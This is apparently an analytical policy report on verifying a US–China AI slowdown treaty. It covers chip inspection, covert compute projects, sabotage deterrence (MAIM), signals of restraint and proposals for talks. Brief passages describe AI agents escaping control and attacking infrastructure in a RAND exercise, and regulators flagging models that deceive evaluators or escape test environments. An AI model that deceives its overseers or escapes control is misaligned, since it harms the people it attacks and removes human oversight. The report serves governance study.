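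Inspectors would also have to watch the factories, because a good design is no protection against a badly made chip. Aarne and Petrie propose continuous monitoring, along with close examination of about one finished device in every 1,000, chosen at random. If a cheater slips *n* altered devices into production and inspectors sample a share *p* of all devices, the chance that they pick at least one altered device is:

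1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If inspectors examine one in every 1,000 devices at random, the chance that they examine at least one altered device is about 10 percent if 100 have been altered, 63 percent if 1,000 have and 95 percent if 3,000 have. A project large enough to train a leading model would need many more than 3,000, so random inspection is a strong check on large-scale tampering, assuming inspectors recognise an altered device when they examine it. It would do little against someone who needed only one altered device, for example to steal a model.

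These devices would not cover the millions of chips already sold. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. In July 2026, Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* put the technology for monitoring data centres one to two years away. The two estimates may be for different devices, but the expected wait does not seem to have shortened much.

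Money is probably not the main obstacle. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data centre. Companies spend far more than that on chips. Kokotajlo was still urging engineers to build and test the devices.

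### How large a project the missing chips could support

No inspection would find every chip, so the two governments would have to decide how many missing chips they could tolerate. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed public attempt to work this out. It describes an imagined future, up to 2040, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and inspect each other's data centres.

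In Plan A's scenario, the world has computing power equal to about 200 million H100 chips at the start of 2029, with roughly half of it used for AI research. Plan A estimates that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the total (an 80 percent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins a year before the agreement and that the United States enforces the rules competently. Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, reports that inspectors could trace all but 1.5 percent of existing chips.

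The table compares several amounts of missing compute with the 100 million H100-equivalents used for declared research. The fourth row assumes that China has a quarter of the world's chips, about the share that CSIS's figures for the two countries imply.

| Missing compute | H100-equivalents | Declared research compute for each missing unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent of the world's | 200,000 | 500 |
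| The covert project in Plan A | 500,000 | 200 |
| The team's median estimate of what China could divert | 1.5 million | 67 |
| 1.5 percent of China's | 750,000 | 133 |
| 1.5 percent of the world's | 3 million | 33 |

If research depended only on compute, the 500,000-chip project would need almost 17 years to do what all the declared projects did in a month. It could move faster by using their ideas, but Alexander reports that the team still expects a project with the missing 1.5 percent to take more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion that could give China a decisive advantage.

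A project this much smaller than its rivals would still have about five times as many chips as the biggest training runs CSIS described. It could probably easily train a model as good as those of 2025.

The size of the declared projects protects the honest country only while those projects keep advancing. In Plan A, they do so under a rising limit until the mid-2030s. In Gan's example, where the leader stops completely, a much slower follower catches up in a year. The same number of missing chips would therefore be much more dangerous under a total pause.

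Tracing 98.5 percent of chips also looks ambitious, because Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China through 2025 is already larger than the covert project in Plan A. Most of those chips are probably in ordinary data centres, and an honest Chinese government could declare them. A government that intended to cheat could use them to start a covert project, although they would be several years old by 2029.

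### Plan A's covert project

In one branch of Plan A, the Chinese government signs the agreement and builds a secret AI project beneath a hydroelectric power station. Plan A works out how much electricity the project would need, how it might obtain smuggled chips and how quickly its research would advance. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 500,000 of them would draw 350 megawatts, not counting cooling. Newer chips do more computation with the same electricity, but the project would still need a large power supply.

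The AI Futures Project puts the covert project's chance of success at less than 10 percent. To succeed, it must both stay hidden and advance fast enough. For example, if it had a 30 percent chance of each and the two were independent, its chance of doing both would be 9 percent.

The two requirements also conflict. A project with more chips advances faster but is harder to hide, because it has to divert those chips, use more electricity and employ more people. A small project may take so long that it no longer matters. The branch seems to imply that the Chinese project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, four years after the declared projects. It would also have to stay secret for more than a decade while detection methods improved.

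The estimate is a judgement about one scenario, and the team disagreed about covert projects while writing it. The project in the branch has only a third of the compute in their median estimate of what China could divert, although that median does not account for the chance of detection. A larger project would be faster. The result also depends on competent American enforcement, which is far from certain after the long delay in the Megaspeed case.

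Plan A says less about American cheating. Alexander explains that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while other countries follow their own interests. But an American covert project could be more dangerous than a Chinese one, because the United States has more chips. If it had three-quarters of the 200 million H100-equivalents, a missing 1.5 percent would be 2.25 million, three times the Chinese figure calculated the same way. Chinese inspectors would therefore need stricter accounting to get the same protection.

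### Why a covert project might still be worth trying

A covert project might appeal to Beijing even if it had little chance of winning. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would gain from signing Plan A and cheating whatever happened, because the agreement would slow the United States down.

An American slowdown gives China a good reason to sign an agreement but a weaker reason to cheat on it. China would get the slowdown by signing, with or without a secret project, and would lose it if the United States discovered the project and resumed its own work. The reason to cheat is stronger if Beijing expects the agreement to collapse anyway. A covert project would then be insurance, and it could be valuable even if it never reached superintelligence first.

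Better algorithms could let the missing chips do more. Suppose the compute needed for a given result halved every year. After five years, 500,000 chips could do work that would have taken 16 million at the start. The declared projects would benefit from the same algorithms, but the treaty might forbid them to use the gain.

Kokotajlo answers that the danger from small projects depends on how fast AI can advance in general. If a covert project could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny share of the world's compute, then without a treaty the declared projects could do it in a few months. Anyone worried about small projects should therefore worry even more about the present race.

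If progress needs little compute, the race is more dangerous, which strengthens the case for an agreement, but cheating is also easier. Alexander accepts that chip tracking will eventually stop working. Once someone can train a dangerous model on the kind of hardware a university owns, anyone could be hiding enough of it. Partly for this reason, Plan A treats the agreement as a way to gain a decade or two for safety research.

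A covert project could also learn from developers that follow the agreement, because Plan A would require them to publish how they train their models so that outsiders could spot dangerous work. The team replies that the agreement would deliberately slow work on algorithms and let most progress come from more compute. Leaked ideas would then help a covert project less, because it could not obtain data centres the same way. Companies would also have less reason to invest in new algorithms if competitors could use them immediately.

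That reply depends on regulators recognising and stopping research that makes AI more efficient. But secrecy might not work much better. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated all the American AI companies, so China may be getting many of their ideas anyway. He offers no direct evidence, but the companies' fairly weak security makes this plausible.

Another reader of the blog expected new kinds of hardware to escape the system. Devices that calculate with physical processes instead of digital logic might be millions of times more efficient, and by 2030 to 2035 one might run a model as large as today's best on about 20 watts. Power stations would then no longer help reveal a covert project. The prediction assumes that laboratory examples will scale up. It also covers only running a finished model, which is much easier than training one.

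Inspectors could respond to gradual changes in hardware by updating their list of controlled chips. Aarne and Petrie want the two countries to review the technical limits regularly and renegotiate them when necessary. A sudden change would be harder to handle, especially if the new devices came from factories that nobody was watching.

### When inspections reveal too much

A country under inspection has to reveal enough to show that it is keeping an agreement, but what it reveals may also help its rival to attack or overtake it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. It finds evidence of the problem in the arms races before the Second World War and during the Cold War, and in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War of 1991.

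Suppose the United States would trust China only if inspectors could see at least 60 percent of what happened in Chinese data centres, while China would feel unsafe if they saw more than 50 percent. No level of inspection would satisfy both, even if both wanted the treaty and neither intended to cheat. They could reach an agreement if a better inspection method gave the United States the same confidence from seeing only 40 percent.

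The secrets at risk in AI data centres include training methods, finished models, military uses and the locations of the chips. Privacy-preserving checks are most useful for protecting the models and code. Some AI chips can already run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot see into. The two countries could agree on a test, run it on a model inside this area and see only the result. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not keep out a well-funded state, and that the tests are still at an early stage. In future, an AI system might examine a model and report only whether it broke the rules, but nobody yet knows how to build one that both governments would trust.

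Other methods protect secrets by collecting less information. Limits on connections between chips require no access to code. A chip that reports its location can give a general area instead of an address. However, an attacker would probably already know where many of the biggest data centres are, since they are large enough to see from space. A treaty would help the attacker mainly by revealing smaller sites and the exact number of chips in each.

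Plan A would instead make most AI research public. Data centres that serve customers would stay private, but developers would publish in real time what their research data centres were doing. Kokotajlo argues that monthly inspectors might miss something between visits or not understand what they saw, while rival companies and governments reading the records would quickly notice dangerous work. Publishing the records would make cheating in a declared data centre much harder. But each government would have to let its rival read its companies' most valuable research, which both have so far treated as something to protect.

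Military AI would be the hardest to open to inspection. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political difficulties in checking AI inside weapons and other mobile devices. A treaty could exclude those devices and cover only large data centres. But armed forces use large data centres too, and exempting theirs would leave an obvious place to hide a covert project.

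Harack thinks research and changes in government policy could soon lower the costs and security risks of verification. But most of the privacy-preserving methods would help only at declared sites, because inspectors cannot install a sealed processor or a power meter in a building they do not know about. To rule out a hidden data centre, they might have to enter a military base or a tunnel that had nothing to do with AI. An honest government could have good reasons to refuse, and inspectors could not tell its refusal from that of a government hiding a project.

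## What happens when one side suspects cheating

Suppose the treaty with the 100-unit cap is in force, and American satellites photograph new power lines running into a tunnel in western China. The lines could carry about as much electricity as the covert project in Plan A would need, and China has declared no data centre there. The tunnel could hold a covert AI project, but also a missile base or an ordinary factory.

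American analysts would compare the photographs with chip sales, intercepted messages and reports from informants. They would probably end up with an estimate, say a 40 percent chance that China was cheating. Washington would then ask Beijing to explain. A refusal to let inspectors in would prove little, so the president might have to choose a response without knowing much more than before.

| American response | If China is cheating | If China is honest |
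|---|---|---|
| Press for an inspection | Could expose the project, unless China moves the chips first | Could end the dispute, but might reveal other secrets |
| Sanctions | Make cheating more expensive, but leave the project running | Punish China for keeping its word |
| Resume development | Stops the United States falling further behind | Ends the treaty for no reason |
| Sabotage | Delays the project | Invites retaliation against American data centres |
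| Military force | Could destroy the project, at the risk of war | Could start a war by mistake |

### How sure to be before acting

Gan's payoffs give a rough idea of how sure the president should be that China is cheating before openly resuming development. Staying in the treaty is worth 2.5 if China is honest and 0.6 if it is secretly advancing, while a race between both countries is worth 1.0. If the chance of cheating is 40 percent, staying has an expected value of 1.74, which is higher than the value of a race, so the president should keep investigating. Resuming becomes the better choice only if the chance of cheating is above 79 percent.

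The threshold depends heavily on how bad losing would be. A president who expected permanent Chinese domination might value losing at −2 instead of 0.6, which would lower the threshold to 33 percent, low enough for the same photographs to justify a race.

Jason Ross Arnold describes the two possible mistakes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). In a false alarm, Washington sees China stockpiling chips for what is only a national cloud computing service, sabotages its data centres, and China retaliates. In a missed violation, American spies overlook a powerful new model design, nobody responds, and China reaches superintelligence first.

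Analysts can wrongly accuse honest sites, which could destroy the treaty after only a few cases, or they can miss a secret project, which could decide the race to AGI even if it happens once. Without better evidence, they can make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common. Suppose they are watching 20 suspicious sites, one of which hides a secret project. If they raise the alarm on weak evidence, they might have a 90 percent chance of catching the project but also accuse about four honest sites. If they insist on strong evidence, they might accuse no honest sites but have only a 40 percent chance of catching the project.

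A government may therefore hedge before it has proof of cheating. Suppose a secret Chinese project would become decisive after six months, and the United States needs two months to restart its own work. Washington then has four months from the project's start to decide whether to restart, and it may notice nothing for the first three. If it has kept its engineers ready and can restart in two weeks, it has about six more weeks to investigate. That extra time can stop a false alarm from ending the treaty, but Beijing could mistake the readiness for preparation to cheat.

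### The threat of sabotage

A government that suspects a secret bid for superintelligence could also attack the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, named this threat mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that rivals who feared domination or a loss of control would sabotage a state close to superintelligence, and that the threat of sabotage would discourage states from trying to build it.

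The side that suspected cheating would start with small acts of sabotage. Its spies might corrupt a training run without revealing who they were. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the developer another chance to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks. They describe a situation they think may soon exist anyway and suggest ways to keep it stable. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats the prediction and the recommendation separately. This seems right, because someone could expect governments to sabotage each other's AI and still think sabotage is a terrible policy.

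The threat can deter only if each government can see what the other is building. Each has to know where the other's large data centres are, and whether a particular one is training a dangerous model or just running a chatbot. Above all, it has to recognise an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs working this way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that both sides must be capable of sabotage for the threat to be mutual.

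A well-hidden project would escape the threat of sabotage, since nobody can attack a data centre they have not found. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the leading data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily. That may be true of the largest data centres, but the covert project in Plan A is smaller and underground.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

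Under mutual assured destruction, neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works differently and say the comparison was mainly a way of explaining the idea.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
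| What the other side threatens | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable the project, then escalate |
| Whether the victim must know who struck | Yes | No, because the project stops either way |
| How long it has to work | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify an agreement |

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences because nuclear deterrence depended on each side staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want countries to build data centres in remote areas, where a rival could strike them without killing many civilians, and to avoid protecting them so heavily that the rival panics. A company that had just spent billions of dollars on a data centre could find this hard to accept.

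### Whether sabotage would deter a cheater

Critics first ask which advance in AI would justify an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, finds no similarly clear event in AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to forestall superintelligence, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI takes over research gradually, so a country can keep advancing without ever taking a step large enough to justify an attack. MIRI also fears that an intelligence recursion could move too fast for a rival to identify and stop.

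Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But the start of a recursion could be harder to notice than a national blackout, because the building where it happens might look no different from outside.

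An AGI treaty could ease this problem by drawing the line earlier. A 300-unit training run would breach the 100-unit cap even if no one could say how dangerous the model was. MIRI recommends similar lines, based on making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres.

Violations are also hard to detect. Arnold thinks governments may focus so closely on chips and data centres that they miss better algorithms. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less money and equipment than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Arnold adds that a spy who checks a rival's progress can also steal its methods, so checking increases suspicion.

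Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but a government that has prepared sabotage could also use it in response to a mistaken suspicion. They also expect the threat of sabotage to give countries a reason to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a government would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to persuade other countries to accept them.

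Sabotage might also achieve too little. Developers save copies of a model during training, so after an attack they could resume from the last good copy. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. None of these countries could have retaliated nearly as strongly as the United States and China could against each other.

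In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that giving up a project leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. If rivals had a 70 percent chance of stopping the project, continuing would still leave a 30 percent chance of success, while giving up would leave none. To make the country give up, the threat of sabotage would have to include some further punishment.

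Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if the rival keeps going. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less risky methods if those attracted less sabotage. Ignoring repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions. They doubt any state would continue under steadily harsher attacks. This last argument is their best answer to Rehman and colleagues, but it relies on escalation, which also makes the policy dangerous.

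The danger could grow as data centres become more secure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects could resist hackers and saboteurs, the only threat left would be missiles. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation gives the fastest economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of striking first to the model makes the rivalry even less stable.

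Some RAND researchers would rather make sabotage less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry tough enough to survive an attack. That strategy conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying fairly easy to disable.

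### How a leading country could show restraint

A rival may attack because it fears what the leader would do with superintelligence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could show that it would not use a decisive lead to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling". They model the problem as a game between two states, played here by the United States and China:

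1. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and China does not know which.
2. The United States sends a signal of restraint, such as a promise or a payment.
3. China either starts a preventive war, which is costly for both, or waits.
4. If China waits, the United States gains a decisive lead and chooses whether to trample China.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country would lose 30 in a war. If the United States trampled China, China would lose 100, and the United States would gain 100 if its government were aggressive but nothing if it were restrained. If the United States promised restraint and would lose 20 in reputation by breaking its word, an aggressive government would still gain 80 by trampling China. The promise is believable only if the United States would lose at least 100 by breaking it. Both kinds of government would then keep it, so China would not need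 to know which kind it faced.

Accepting a large loss in advance does not help the US government show that it is restrained. A restrained government would accept a loss of up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 130, because it would avoid the same war and also be able to override China's interests. A government that accepts a larger loss is therefore more likely to be aggressive.

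| Kind of signal | Possible example | Would it reassure China? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of breaking a promise | A public pledge to respect sovereignty | Only if the cost exceeds the gain from trampling |
| Cost paid now | Research on making AI obey such a pledge | No, an aggressive state would pay it too |
| Cost paid later whatever happens | Continued spending on that research | No, for the same reason |
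| Cost recovered by keeping the promise | Chips held abroad that the country could lose | Possibly, if the loss is large enough |

In the last example, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control. It could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked China. Patell and Guest see two weaknesses in such arrangements. Assets that seem valuable today might matter little to a country made rich by AI, and a country with a decisive lead might take the chips back.

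American intentions could also change. A restrained president's promise is little evidence of how the next one would act, and even the same president might become more aggressive once domination was possible. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could require its approval before a first strike and close the exceptions that let presidents delay telling it about covert operations. The wording would matter, because one earlier bill covered only combat expected to last more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might take only an afternoon. China would also have to believe that a president would obey the law.

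A stronger guarantee would be to build AI that refused to help with trampling. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably. China would also have to confirm that the United States had no other AI without this restriction, which is the same problem as finding a covert project.

China might not need complete reassurance. With the numbers above, it would attack only if it thought the chance of being trampled was above 30 percent. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive lead is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States will get one and a 50 percent chance that the United States would use it. The overall chance is 15 percent, so China waits. If an American breakthrough then convinced China that a decisive lead was possible and that the United States would get it, the chance would rise to 50 percent and China would attack, even though its opinion of American intentions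 had not changed.

Patell and Guest are therefore more optimistic about restraint while the rival remains uncertain. But a failed signal could be dangerous, because Washington might not learn that Beijing disbelieved the signal until the attack began. Some signals could even cause alarm, such as new rules for AI-designed weapons, which might suggest that the United States was about to acquire them. If China discovered a covert American project while a treaty was in force, it would have reason to raise all three estimates.

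### When an accident looks like an attack

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", a RAND exercise about a crisis in which an AI accident resembles an attack. Participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. They learned that a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

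Participants wanted nearly opposite responses depending on who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. A president who wrongly blamed China could spend the first week mobilising against the country whose help the United States most needed. Participants also looked for steps useful in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

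The incident channel that the two governments promised in September could help establish the facts. If a Chinese company lost control of an agent, officials in Beijing could warn Washington before the agent did much damage, list the accounts and servers it was using, and explain how to block it. They could also ask the Americans to disconnect some US systems.

The channel cannot make a denial believable, because a government that had launched the attack would send the same message. Washington would have better reason to believe a denial from Beijing if it came with evidence Washington could test, such as a command that shut the agent down or records that matched traces on American computers. But a clever attacker could prepare such evidence too, and an honest government might not want to reveal how its systems work.

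The channel is also useless if the developer hides the escape from its own government. Under an AGI treaty, that government might have a reason to stay silent too, because reporting an agent that escaped from a forbidden 300-unit model would mean admitting a violation.

MAIM could make such accidents harder to interpret. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it. But the RAND participants cared more about who was responsible than about almost anything else. If the United States and China were secretly sabotaging each other's AI, each would have reason to blame the other when its own systems failed.

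### What crisis simulations have shown

RAND has also run an exercise about a race to AGI, called "Two Moonshots". *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies tell the participants that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

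The participants disagreed mainly about how much it mattered to be first. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted to act more aggressively, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. They also wanted a way to check whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claim were realistic. A real president would have the same trouble judging a report of a covert project, since a 12-month plan may be only an ambition.

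In another game, Intelligence Rising, teams play AI companies and governments, including the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a government that thinks it is falling behind will sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. MIRI describes a calmer pattern in the tabletop exercises it has seen, in which the two countries often sabotaged each other in secret. This slowed AI development but never stopped it.

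These exercises are weak evidence about what governments would do. The RAND exercises lasted only two hours, and the participants all advised the American president, so nobody played Xi. In the four runs of "Robot Insurgency", 17 of the 50 participants were current or former American officials and the rest were analysts. The organisers designed the exercises to find gaps in American planning, not to estimate how likely war was. None started with an AGI treaty in force, so they show how people react to a frightening rival but not how much a signed agreement would calm or anger them.

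Two other simulations set the United States against China but were not about AGI. In Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas's *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, participants from government, the armed forces, industry and universities decided how to use a new AI tool during a crisis over Taiwan. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of Congress played the American side in a cyber conflict, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese side. The agent might imitate Chinese hackers fairly well, but it would have seen few examples of how Chinese leaders respond to being accused of breaking a treaty.

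## Agreements designed to work without trust

Proposals for how the United States and China could deal with AI together range from regular talks with no binding limits to a halt that could last decades. All of them assume that the two governments will go on distrusting each other, so each needs to give a suspicious government a reason other than trust to take part. The table compares six of them, including the one in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, published just before the September dialogue.

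| Proposal | What it limits | What each side gives up | After a breach | Why a distrustful government might join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Street: talks only | Nothing | Almost nothing | Nothing to breach | Talks cost little and could calm a crisis |
| Xiao: narrow cooperation | Some cyberattacks, through voluntary lists | A few options for its hackers, some secrecy about accidents | Loss of trust | Both countries fear criminals, terrorists and accidents |
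| Center for American Progress: talks on pace | Nothing at first, perhaps the speed of development later | Secrecy about safety research | The talks might end | Both fear losing control of AI |
| McGuire: pressure first | China's access to chips now, perhaps both countries' models later | China loses chips; the US might later accept modest limits | American reprisals | China would fear superior American AI |
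| MIRI: a halt | Large training runs and some research | The US loses its lead; both lose new AI | Sanctions, then disruption | Both would fear extinction |
| Plan A: a slowdown | How capable models may be | The US loses its lead; both lose secrecy and full control of their data centres | Each can disable the other's new data centres | A tie is better than losing the race or losing control |

### Talking without signing limits

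The R Street Institute wants American officials to discuss shared concerns with China, set up crisis channels and work towards common views on military AI, but to refuse any enforceable limit. It worries that officials who need a success to announce will end up agreeing to such a limit, especially because the Treasury, which knows more about tariffs than AI safety, leads the talks. The September agreements roughly follow this design, since they don't set any limits.

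Talks alone leave the AI race unchanged. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the United States could lose the race, that the race could start a war, and that people could lose control of AI. A crisis channel helps reduce the risk of war but does little about the other two. R Street objects that limits on American companies would let other countries catch up. This objection is serious for a treaty nobody can verify, but weaker if inspectors can count chips.

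Talks could still reduce suspicion. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues that each side should learn enough about the other's fears and safety work to keep suspicion from becoming "an excuse for reckless acceleration". Chinese developers could disclose much more, since only five of the ten leading ones published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia AI, a research group. The article also recommends keeping the talks separate from the economic contest, but the two governments have already made them part of their trade negotiations.

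### Starting with shared enemies and accidents

Xiao would begin with dangers that neither government wants:

- **Misuse by criminals and terrorists.** The two countries could name critical infrastructure that AI-enabled cyberattacks should spare, and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities.
- **Malfunctions.** A joint technical working group could compare testing methods and agree how to report incidents.
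- **Effects on society.** The governments could work together on protecting children and helping workers whose jobs change.

Xiao suggests that the relevant agencies start by naming contact points for emergencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis system. The people who best understand a failing model usually work at a company or university, but only officials can deal with a foreign government, so each country would also need to connect its own experts and officials.

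The United States and China could do all of this and still race to AGI. Xiao wants the dialogue to prevent avoidable crises and accepts that it will not end their competition. This makes the proposal easy to accept, but accepting it would not show whether either country would agree to a limit that hurt its interests.

### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thinks small agreements can lead to larger ones. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he called the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons "a breaking of the seal". McGuire considers that promise a poor template because he believes nuclear weapons are the only military field in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

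Later events fit McGuire's view better. The two governments held no official AI dialogue for almost two years after the nuclear promise. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but it did not seem very interested. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm in Washington and Beijing over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the idea of official talks in May 2026.

Chinese views have also changed. Four people who attended the 2024 Geneva talks told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry. China's latest AI safety framework now names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators and escape from test environments. But the framework is only guidance, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, published in The Indian Express. Chinese regulators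 can inspect training data and algorithms, but no independent evaluator has a right to stay inside a lab while it trains a model.

Small agreements may help most once leaders already want a larger one. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* ranks incident channels as the most feasible form of cooperation, followed by common safety tests. Any limit on hacking ability would require the two countries to agree on how much is too much, and common tests could help them do that. The tests would not make either leader want a harder agreement, but they would make one quicker to negotiate.

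### China's conditions for talking about speed

The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to discuss "pacing the frontier", or moderating the speed at which companies develop the most advanced AI. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to support this in an open letter, without defining how it would work. The think tank proposed five results for the September talks:

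- an emergency line for urgent AI safety concerns
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require a slowdown
- a regular working group on pacing
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on keeping AI under control
- a statement by the two presidents about the danger of losing control

The governments agreed on a communication channel and further talks that month, but did not define a threat that would make them slow down.

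The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the talks. CCTV asked Washington to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition, and to prove that any rules worked equally well against American companies, for example by investigating Anthropic and letting outsiders audit it.

The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the demand about its own companies. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. That assessment seems generous, because these are state actions and Beijing would be negotiating with the federal government. Washington in effect licenses the most advanced American models, but it keeps the rules secret, so Chinese officials cannot see how strict they are.

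Beijing's deeper fear is that the United States will use AI safety to hold China back. The commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) has warned of this, according to The Korea Times. Sullivan says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". In July, Xi opposed "placing one country's security over that of others". His government has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and backs two United Nations initiatives, which would give China more say over the rules. The CCTV post's suggestion of "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities may be the nearest thing to a Chinese proposal for limits.

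American officials expect China to refuse to pause. "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said that China had already rejected a slowdown. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he added, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

The Center for American Progress replies that the two countries can discuss the pace of AI development without committing to a pause, and that Chinese cooperation could remove Bessent's reason for refusing one. It also thinks the United States could gain from publishing its safety research even if China published none, because Chinese companies might use the methods in models they release worldwide. That works only if the research does not also make the models more capable, which is hard to guarantee.

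### Pressure before negotiation

McGuire would close the gaps in American export controls before any serious negotiation. These gaps include legal chip sales, rented computing power, smuggling and the sale of chipmaking technology. He expects the resulting American lead to make Beijing willing to negotiate to get even modest limits on American AI, and afraid to cheat because the United States could use its superior models to expose cheating.

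He thinks the United States should neither loosen its controls and hope that China keeps its word, nor wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change Beijing's mind. His best reply to critics is that both alternatives are gambles.

Pressure could make Beijing both more willing to sign an agreement and more determined to catch up. The threat of sanctions may have helped to reduce Chinese commercial hacking, but the Associated Press notes that China made major advances in AI during years of chip restrictions. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. A deliberate attempt to build a two-year lead could easily provoke China.

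McGuire's plan also leaves China little to gain from negotiating. He wants to keep export controls out of the safety dialogue, so China could not regain access to chips by accepting limits on its AI. China's main reward would be limits on American models, which the United States would have less reason to offer once it was two years ahead.

### A halt that could last decades

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, want to stop AI development well before superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a worldwide coalition as the first members of its executive council. The proposal would limit each training run to 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of the number DeepSeek used to train R1. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

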